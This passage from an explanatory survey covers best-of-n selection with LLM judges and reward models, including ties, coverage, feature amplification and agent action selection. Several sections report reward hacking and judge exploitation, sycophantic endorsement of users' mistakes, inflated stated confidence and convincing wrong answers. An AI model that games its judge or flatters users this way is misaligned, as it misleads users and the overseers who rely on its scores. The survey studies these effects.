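Judges can also rank another model's answers better than those of the generator they serve. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on answers from a public dataset. It correctly ordered 76% of that dataset's pairs but only 59% of pairs written by the researchers' generator. Another reward model, trained on the generator's answers, correctly ordered 63% of the public pairs and 66% of the generator's.

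The candidates in the main study came from different models and instructions, so it is not a pure case of best-of-n. Landesberg also ran a pilot closer to ordinary use, with four fresh samples from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. The main study is also limited by its reference labels, which Landesberg took as given from released data. Its results therefore measure agreement with those labels and only indirectly measure true quality.

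### Ties and direct comparison

Part of GPT-5's weakness came from coarse scoring. It could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. For 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so the system had to pick among them at random.

Kwok and colleagues reduce ties by using the judge's expected mark instead of the mark it prints. An LLM judge computes a probability for every possible mark before it prints one, and the expected mark is the average weighted by those probabilities. If the judge puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 for one answer, and 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 for another, it prints 8 both times, but the expected marks are 8.4 and 7.6. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line, printed marks tied 27% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge,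 using 20 score levels instead of one raised the share of right–wrong pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging repeated verdicts and combining separate criteria brought similar gains.

Breaking a tie helps only if the judge then favors the better answer. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

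Direct comparison helped much more in Landesberg's best-of-2 test. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs in two ways, first scoring each answer separately, then seeing both answers together and choosing A, B or tie. With direct comparison, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference labels differed. GPT-5 picked an answer in 97.9% of these pairs when it compared them directly, and 78.5% of those picks were right. It could evidently distinguish many answers to which it had given the same score. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both recovery figures, so the improvement is more informative than the 61.2% itself.

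With four candidates, pairwise judging did not always beat separate scoring. In one analysis, adding up the available pairwise results raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompt had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. In a stricter test that compared every pair, over 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, recovery was 12.3% with pairwise judging and 26.2% with separate scores, and pairwise judging used 2.4 times as many tokens. Over 40 prompts with GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%.

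One reason may be that a tie leads to a random choice, while a wrong comparison leads the system towards a worse answer, so forcing a decision helps only when the judge's comparisons are accurate enough. GPT-5's 79.8% here is also far above its 21.0% in the main study, but these samples were small, and recovery figures from different test sets are not directly comparable. The tests do show that pairwise judging needs testing with the number of candidates a system will actually use.

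### Coverage and selection

For questions with right and wrong answers, the system's accuracy is the product of two numbers:

accuracy of the returned answer = coverage × chance that the judge picks a right answer when the pool contains one

Coverage, also called pass@n, is the chance that at least one of the n candidates is right. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for measuring all three quantities separately, because a system can improve one without improving the others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation–verification gap as coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answer.

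Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how wide this gap can become. They drew 10,000 solutions from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. To estimate coverage for a smaller number of solutions, k, without sampling again, they used subsets of the pool, much as Nakano and colleagues did for best-of-n. If c of N solutions are right, a random subset of k contains at least one right solution with probability 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k).

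Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing these accuracies by coverage shows that this method picked a correct answer for 49% of the problems that had one among 100 samples, and 42% of those that had one among 10,000. The problems that gained a correct answer from the extra samples were mostly ones the generator solved very rarely. Majority voting cannot find such rare solutions, and the reward model seldom ranked them first.

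Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning in 105 solutions that reached the right answer to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found it valid in over 90% of them. The right answers were therefore not mostly lucky guesses, and a better judge would have had sound solutions to choose from.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small experiment with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, measured how quickly accuracy falls below coverage as the judge makes more errors. It started with a checker that was always right and reversed its verdicts at random. With no reversals, best-of-32 answered 77% of questions correctly, which equalled coverage. Reversing 10% of verdicts reduced this to 53%, and reversing 30% reduced it to 29%. Random choice gave about 21%, as did a checker that looked only at the answer's format. A 10% error rate lowers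 accuracy this much because, on a hard question, the few wrong answers that pass can outnumber the right ones.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates three causes of failure in selecting programs by model-written tests. It used up to 500 programs per task from a seven-billion-parameter coding model. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the selection method CodeT returned a correct program for 54.7% of tasks. The best possible rule using the same test results would have reached 61.7%, so CodeT's rule lost 7 points. Another 18.6 points were lost because right and wrong programs often behaved identically on the tests, so no rule using only those results could separate them. In the remaining fifth of tasks, no program was correct.

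The gap between accuracy and coverage persists in recent work with newer models. Buvanesh and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, choose among 128 of their own solutions to mathematics, code and puzzle problems. Scoring random groups of four raised peak accuracy on mathematics and puzzles by 2 to 7 points over the strongest earlier method they tested, but made little difference on code. Accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

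Buvanesh and colleagues explain why more judging does not close the gap. Suppose the judge ranks a given wrong answer above a given right one with probability p. They split this error rate into the variance, p(1 − p), and the squared bias, p². Averaging repeated verdicts pushes p towards 0 if the right answer has the higher average score. If the wrong answer does, averaging pushes p towards 1, and the judge makes the same mistake more consistently. They estimate that such consistent errors make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the amount of judging grows.

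Even leading models could still gain much from better selection. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, making five attempts instead of one raised coverage by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Only a perfect judge choosing among the five attempts would achieve the full gains.

Learned judges come close to perfect selection on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested selection on Countdown, a number puzzle, counting only prompts whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. A learned verifier had a selection error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. On open-ended medical and scientific questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the average gain from selection kept growing, from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2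 with 40. Their judges had detailed rubrics for each question, and the final grading also used rubrics. Choosing well is harder when the judge has only a general instruction to prefer the better answer.

A verifier can also score well at selection by answering the question itself and picking the candidate that matches its answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, points out that a verifier may therefore beat majority voting just because it answers the question better than the generator does. The experiments separated this effect from real use of the candidates and found evidence of both. The weakest verifier gained the most from having the candidates, but weak verifiers also relied on an answer's position instead of the video.

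### Why a perfect ranker is best for selection but can be slow for training

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, for any generator and any n. It always picks the candidate with the highest true quality, and no other judge choosing from the same set can do better. Even if a judge scores four answers 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500, best-of-4 returns the best one as long as the order is right.

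Those small gaps can seriously slow policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Each update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, by amounts that depend on how far apart the scores are. When the scores of the generator's likely answers barely differ, the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so with everything else fixed, a thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum ten times longer.

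Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a large number would widen the gaps between them, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models they compared on a common scale. Even on that scale, a judge can give the likely answers similar scores, for instance if its scores vary mainly among answers that the generator almost never writes.

An experiment tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, using a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Squeezing those scores together without changing their order produced a perfect ranker whose scores had a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the generator's answers. Training with the perfect ranker raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the training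 data, training with one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true scores.

Accuracy still matters in longer training, because true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall. But a judge's value for training can differ from its value for selection. Zhang and colleagues replaced LLM judges' true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better generator in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they left fewer answers tied.

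## Which features of an answer selection makes more common

A judge's scores vary with features of an answer such as its length, its tone and whether it agrees with the user. Selection makes the features that accompany high scores more common. The simplest case is a feature that the judge always prefers, so that any candidate with it outscores every candidate without it. If a share p of the generator's answers has the feature, the system returns an answer without it only when all n candidates lack it:

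chance that the selected answer has the feature = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 5% of the generator's answers have a certain feature, and the judge always picks an answer with that feature when there is one. All 16 candidates lack it with probability 0.95^16, or 44%, so best-of-16 returns an answer with the feature 56% of the time. With 64 candidates, this rises to 96%.

| Share of the generator's answers | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
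|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | almost 100% |

While n is small, a rare feature becomes almost n times as common, the most any judge can achieve. Its rate passes one half when n reaches about 0.69/p, where p is the feature's rate before selection. For a 5% feature, that takes 14 candidates. The same arithmetic applies to answers that exploit a flaw in the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n's ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

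*Are we really tilting?* (2026), a study of the flow and diffusion models that generate images, checked the formula on a toy generator with two equally common kinds of output. The reward was 1 for one kind and 0 for the other. Best-of-n returned the rewarded kind with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, as predicted. Steering the generator along the slope of the reward did no better than chance, because a reward with a single step has almost no slope.

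### Weak preferences and correlated features

Most preferences are weaker than this. A feature's rate among selected answers is then the average of its rates at each percentile of the judge's scores, weighted by the best-of-n multiplier. As n grows, the weight moves to the highest percentiles, so the rate approaches the feature's rate among the highest-scored answers.

Suppose again that 5% of all answers have the feature, but that the share rises steadily from 2.5% at the bottom of the judge's ranking to 7.5% at the top. The judge then ranks an answer with the feature above one without it 59% of the time. Best-of-16 raises the feature's rate to 7.2% and best-of-64 raises it to 7.4%. The rate cannot exceed 7.5%, however many candidates are sampled.

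The ceiling depends on how the feature affects extreme scores. If the feature instead adds a fixed bonus to normally distributed scores, a bonus of 0.31 standard deviations produces the same 59% win rate. The feature's rate is then about 8% at n = 16 and 12% at n = 1,000, and it keeps rising slowly as n grows, because answers with the feature make up a larger share at higher scores. The pairwise win rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of strong selection.

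Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the change:

change in the feature's rate = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

Here g is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it, U is the answer's percentile in the judge's ranking, and Cov is the covariance over the generator's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with the feature have a higher average U^(n−1) than those without it.

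Under the formula, selection can make a feature more common even if the judge doesn't detect it. For example, if a judge scores answers only by length, and numbered lists appear in 10% of all answers but 30% of the longest ones, selection pushes the rate of lists towards 30%.

Such side effects can change direction with the kind of prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.18 between an answer's length and its sycophancy score over 1,200 answers. The correlation was 0.55 for prompts that invoked an authority and −0.16 for prompts that sought praise, where the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. LLM judges assigned the scores, and the audit could not rule out that the judges were rewarding length itself.

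*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all these posters to be at fault. After controls for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A judge that favored long answers would tend to reduce flattery on such posts, but could increase it where flattery takes more words.

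### The selection differential

The selection differential for a feature is its rate among the answers the judge picks minus its rate under random picking from the same pools. In the Moon example, two of the four candidates, A and C, correctly call the enlargement an illusion, so random picking returns the correct claim 50% of the time. The judge picks B, which does not make this claim, so the differential for this prompt is −50 percentage points. A useful estimate averages the differential over many prompts.

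The subtraction separates the judge's contribution from the generator's. If 80% of selected answers contain bullet points and 80% of the candidates do too, the differential is zero, and the generator accounts for the bullet points. Computing both rates from the same pools also removes the effects of differences between prompts and of chance in sampling. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models that select answers across prompts, similarly uses random selection as its baseline for quality.

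A feature can have a small differential even when the judge strongly prefers it. At n = 16, a feature the judge always prefers has a differential of 51 points if 5% of candidates have it, but at most 5 points if 95% do, because its rate among selected answers cannot exceed 100%. If only 1 candidate in 10,000 has the feature, the differential is at most 0.15 points.

The differential also doesn't show why a judge chose an answer. A judge may pick longer answers because they are more complete rather than because they are longer. Separating a preference for a feature from a preference for quality requires comparing answers of similar quality, or looking at cases where the better answer lacks the feature.

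Researchers have measured selection differentials for AI agents, but much of the evidence on judges' biases comes from scores on fixed sets of answers. These scores show which features a judge favors, but not how often a generator produces them.

### Length and formatting

Reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are more helpful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures this and related biases with simple counts: characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, pairs of asterisks for bold text, and exclamation marks for openings such as "Sure!". The same counts could also measure these features in the answers a system selects.

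To separate style from quality, *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The test examines a reward model's scores, not the outputs selected with them. A reward model that favors length and formatting will get these pairs wrong.

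Lamparth and colleagues ran best-of-n with five reward models before and after applying published corrections for length. One correction fits a smooth curve of score against length and removes the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all prompts.

The correction worked badly, however, for answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares. On AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models ended up favoring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five reward models ended up favoring longer answers, and the correlation was larger than before for the four strongest.

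The selected answers did not reliably improve. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its starting value in two cases and rose in two others.

### Confident tone and plausible errors

Hedging takes words, so penalizing length can also make answers more confident. Lamparth and colleagues found this when they used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the confidence the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. A judge with the same length penalty might also favor confident candidates, but the experiment did not test selection.

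Selection can distort stated confidence even if the generator is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a generator is right 75% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% to its answers at random, so that its average stated confidence is also 75%. If the judge always picks the answer with the highest stated confidence, best-of-4 raises the average to 86% but leaves accuracy at 75%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves more generally that best-of-n can worsen calibration when the judge never gives a more confident answer a lower score, even if the scores contain no noise.

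Judges can also mistake a plausible answer for a correct one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gave LLM judges mathematics questions from GSM8K with a proposed answer but no reference solution. The answers came from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and only 21% were right. When Qwen3-4B judged its own answers, it accepted 96% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. About 28% of the accepted answers were therefore right, little better than the 21% among all the answers.

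Judges from other model families made similar mistakes. A Llama model accepted 48% of the wrong answers and a Gemma model 76%. They judged single answers, before any training against the judge. Zhou reports that judges also reward convincing errors under best-of-n in programming and competition mathematics.

### Agreement with the user

The most direct evidence on selected outputs concerns sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either states a wrong belief ("I think the answer is Yes") or challenges a first reply ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous reply.

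They then ran best-of-n on ordinary samples from an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less often on the other prompts. The scores from the first experiment therefore predicted the direction of change, even though they were for answers by a different model. When the reward model scores agreement higher, selection makes the user more likely to read an endorsement of their mistake.

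Average scores do not always predict whether selection makes a feature more or less common at a given n. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample for reinforcement learning, and a similar one works for best-of-n. Suppose half of the generator's answers agree with the user, 49% are plain corrections that score lower than the agreeing answers, and 1% are superb corrections that score highest. The selected answer agrees with the user if the pool contains at least one agreeing answer and no superb correction, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.49^n. This probability rises from 50% at n = 1 to 90% at n = 4, then falls to 53% at n = 64 and 8% at n = 256.

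A reward model's preference for agreement can come from the people whose comparisons trained it. Shapira and colleagues show that this preference depends on how labellers choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, since other pairs don't compare the two kinds of answer. A labeller may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. The team therefore conjectures that sycophancy will be stronger when the labeller also wrote the prompt, because the prompt's writer is most likely to hold the mistaken belief.

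### Text from the judge's own model

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) examines self-preference in LLM judges, which it defines as favoring one's own outputs over texts by people or other models. It distinguishes this from self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own outputs apart from other texts, because a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

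Self-preference may be justified if the judge's own answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate kind from a harmful kind, in which the judge favors its own answer even though it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, because models that answered better also judged more accurately. The harmful kind persisted, particularly on questions that the judge answered badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but showed more harmful bias when they made one. Harmful self-preference decreased when judges wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

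These results concern preferences between given texts, and how those preferences affect selection depends on which generator wrote each candidate. If one generator wrote them all, a fixed bonus for its text has no effect because every candidate receives it. Afrin and Shihab point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that only errors that vary between answers to a prompt can change which candidate wins.

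A judge's bonus for its own model's answers matters when the pool also contains answers from other models. If one candidate in four comes from the judge's own model, random picking returns it 25% of the time, and any excess is a selection differential. Part of the excess may be legitimate, because that candidate may be better than the others, so the most informative cases are those in which it is wrong and another is right.

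Even when all the candidates come from one generator, a judge that would get the question wrong may favor candidates that make the same mistake. This is more likely when the judge and the generator share an underlying model, because related models tend to make the same errors.

### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models also differ in the values they favor. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

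Reward models, even those from the same developer, ranked answers very differently. They overvalued frequent words and gave systematically low scores to references to some identity groups. The low scores may be a side effect of training against harmful content. One model placed a word for Black people among its lowest-scoring answers, near words for killers and rapists.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences to the language models from which developers had built the reward models. They compared the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest, using word lists from psychology for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends").

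On questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before they were trained as judges.

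The team also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. Overcoming it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more. In an exploratory test, a gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma remained even after 100,000 comparisons.

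Both studies measured scores, mostly for one-word answers, so they don't show how much these values affect longer selected texts. One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, and the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest while the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. If a generator wrote each word half the time, best-of-4 would return "Love" 94% of the time with the Gemma-based judge and "Freedom" 94% of the time with the Llama-based one.

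### Variety across users

A single judge that picks for every user also makes their answers more alike. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes one of 25 possible treatments several times and a separate value estimate ranks the proposals. As the number of proposals grows, the recommendations for a given patient state concentrate on the highest-ranked treatment that the language model ever proposes.

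Concentrating output on fewer answers may be the aim for a medical decision, but it is less welcome when many answers are good. Suppose many users ask for a novel to read, the generator suggests 20 novels equally often, and the judge always ranks them in the same order.

| n | Users who get the judge's favorite | Chance that two users get the same novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% |
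| 16 | 56% | 39% |
| 64 | 96% | 93% |

At n = 16, 81% of users receive one of the judge's top two novels. The generator still suggests all 20, so a developer who looked only at the candidate pools would see no loss of variety. Different wording can also hide the loss, since two users may read different paragraphs recommending the same book. A coarser judge would preserve more variety. If it gave ten of the novels the same top score and the system broke ties at random, those ten would remain equally likely however large n became.

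Comparing averages can miss some effects of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that selection can change the shape and concentration of a distribution as well as its mean. Suppose a generator writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often, and the judge prefers 200. Best-of-4 then returns a 200-word answer 80% of the time. If the judge treats the other two lengths alike, the average stays at 200 words, so the selection differential for length is zero even though most of the variation is gone.

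Variety across a market also depends on how similar the judges are. If two services used the same generator but their judges' rankings of the 20 novels were unrelated, a user of one and a user of the other would get the same novel 5% of the time on average, the same as without selection. The figure would be higher if the rankings were similar.

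## Selecting whole answers, single steps or single tokens

A judge's influence depends on how often it chooses and how many candidates it gets each time. It can choose once, among finished answers, or repeatedly while the generator is still producing an answer. AI agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, often take dozens of turns on one task, and the system can select an action at every turn.

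Success in a long task depends on many decisions in a row. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, give the example of an agent that makes 80% of its decisions correctly. If it cannot recover from a mistake, it gets 20 decisions in a row right only 1.2% of the time. A perfect judge raises this to 4.5% by picking the best of four finished runs, or to 97% by picking the best of four candidates at every step. A judge's own errors also compound over the 20 steps. If its picks are right 75% of the time instead of 80%, the success rate drops from 1.2% to 0.3%.

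### How KL divergence adds up

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence of the run is the sum of the average divergences of the separate choices. The computer's replies to the agent's commands add nothing to this sum, because a given command in a given state has the same possible results with or without selection.

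One choice among n candidates adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, whichever judge makes it. A run with T choices on average therefore has a limit of:

KL ≤ T × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Choosing the best of 4 finished runs can shift the output distribution by at most 0.636 nats. Choosing the best of 4 at each of 41 turns can shift it by up to 41 times as much, or about 26 nats. A single choice would need about 580 billion finished runs to shift it that far. The limit on how much more likely selection can make a given run also rises, from 4 times for one best-of-4 choice to, in principle, 4^41 times (about 5 × 10^24) for 41 of them.

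These figures are arithmetic, not measurements, and the true divergence is smaller whenever candidates repeat.

### What the judge sees at each level

| Level | What the judge sees | What its choice can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer or run | The finished text, or the full record of a run with its results | Which finished candidate the system returns |
| Turn | The task, the history so far and several proposed actions, none of them carried out | The next action and everything that follows from it |
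| Block | The prompt, the text so far and several possible continuations | The rest of the answer |
| Token | The text so far and the possible next tokens | The rest of the answer |

An early choice can change more of the result, but the judge has less text to evaluate. A judge of finished answers to the Moon question can read candidate B's whole explanation. A judge that chooses after the first few words might see only "The air near the horizon". Those words could lead to the false claim that air magnifies the Moon or to a correction of that belief, so the judge has to estimate how good the finished answer will be.

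### Selection by token and by block

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate model, the prefix scorer, to make this estimate. It predicts the average reward of the finished answer if the generator continued alone from the current point. They compare two ways of training it. The first labels every partial answer with the reward that the complete answer received. The second uses the reward only at the end of the answer. At every earlier point, it trains the scorer to match the average of its own estimates one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities.

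At the level of tokens, the system multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next token by e^(λ × the scorer's estimate), then draws one token from the result instead of drawing n candidates. This is an exponential tilt applied at every token, and λ sets its strength.

To select blocks, the system draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and repeats from there. If M is the length of the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n. With shorter blocks, the user can start reading after the first M tokens instead of waiting for every candidate answer to be finished.

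Mudgal and colleagues first tested the method with length as the reward, because length can be measured without a learned proxy. Blockwise selection with six candidates gave answers about as long as best-of-50 did, at a similar divergence. This is plausible under the addition rule, because three choices among six candidates allow 2.9 nats of divergence, the same as one choice among 50.

The results were weaker when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness. Blockwise selection improved the answers substantially but didn't match best-of-n at equal divergence, and token-level control helped little. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same divergence. The judge's quality may explain part of this. On complete answers from a test set, the reward model agreed with human preferences 71% of the time and the prefix scorers only 63%, a gap that Mudgal and colleagues suspect comes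 from noisy training data.

Comparing methods by number of candidates can make blockwise selection look more efficient than it is. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared selecting 16-token blocks with selecting whole 256-token answers. On worst-case reward, blockwise selection with four candidates per block beat best-of-16. But blockwise selection chose 16 times per answer, so it could diverge from the base model by up to 10.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16.

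Beam search keeps several partial answers at each stage instead of committing to one continuation. When Zhang and colleagues used it with their rubric judges, it improved open-ended answers, as best-of-n did, though the size of the gain depended on the method.

### Choosing an agent's actions with a trained critic

An agent's actions can be hard to undo. A command may delete a file or install the wrong version of a program, and every later decision starts from the changed state. Zainullina and colleagues studied programming agents that work inside Docker containers, which are isolated software environments. Saving and restoring a running container is unreliable because background processes and shared memory may not survive. Replaying earlier commands is slow and can end in a different state. These problems rule out tree search, which must return to an earlier state to try another branch.

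The two remaining methods are to let several runs finish in separate containers and choose among them, or to sample several actions at each step, score them, and execute only the best. For both, Zainullina and colleagues used a critic, a model trained to predict from the history and a proposed action whether the run will succeed. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on 80,000 successful and failed runs from 6,500 programming problems.

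On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a fine-tuned Qwen model succeeded 22.8% of the time alone and 32.4% of the time when the critic chose among four actions at each step. Adding a choice among ten finished runs raised the success rate to 44.1%. The critic also helped GPT-4o, although its training data contained no GPT-4o runs.

The discount factor used to train the critic changed how the agent worked, even though the generator stayed the same. A factor below 1 makes a success count for less the more steps away it is. As the factor approached 1, runs became longer and more of them succeeded. Zainullina and colleagues read the runs and found that a higher factor stopped the agent from skipping steps such as testing its work.

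Success stopped improving at around eight candidates per step, which the researchers attribute to the critic's limited ability to tell actions apart. Selection also raised the critic's scores for failing runs, an effect they call value hacking. They suggest retraining the critic on the runs that selection produces.

### Stronger models as selectors

Training a critic takes many recorded runs. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, asked whether an ordinary language model could choose the actions instead. At each turn, their procedure works as follows:

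1. The generator samples N candidate actions from the same history.
2. The selector, an LLM judge, reads the task, the history and all N candidates in one call. It does not see the generator's reasoning.
3. The selector names one candidate, and the system executes only that one.
4. The system adds the action and its result to the history, and the next turn begins.

The run ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of time or context (the amount of text the model can take in). The selector is instructed to pick the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to mark down premature submissions and actions that have already failed.

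The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were both stronger than either generator. The test used the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts at each. The pass rates in the table are averages over the two selectors, and the ranges show each selector's pass rate.

| Generator | N | Attempts passed | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to N = 1 |
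|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40.4–40.5 | 5.2–5.7 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34.0–34.3 | 8.2–8.7 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41.0–41.2 | 3.6–3.9 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 33.9–36.8 | 5.6–6.3 |

Runs took roughly 40% fewer turns with four candidates and 50% fewer with eight, but the models together wrote about four to nine times as many tokens. These counts exclude the tokens the models read, and the selector has to read the whole history at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues call their study more of a thought experiment than a practical method because of this extra computation.

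Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight helped only one of the four pairings of selector and generator. With Kimi-K3 choosing for Qwen3.6, the number of successful attempts rose from 189 to 207 out of 356. With DeepSeek choosing for the same generator, it fell from 187 to 186. For K2-Horizon, it fell slightly with both selectors.

Selection reduced different kinds of failure in the two generators. At N = 8, the share of Qwen3.6's attempts that ended in a wrong submission fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. K2-Horizon almost stopped running out of context before finishing, but its share of wrong submissions stayed at about 20%.

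### What the selectors preferred

Bhandari and colleagues measured selection differentials by comparing the actions the selectors picked with random picks from the same candidates. Compared with random picking, the selectors more often chose actions that edited files, ran tests or installed software, and less often chose actions that only read or inspected files. They also tended to avoid malformed commands and picked longer actions that chained several commands. Doing more in each turn and wasting fewer turns help explain why the runs were shorter.

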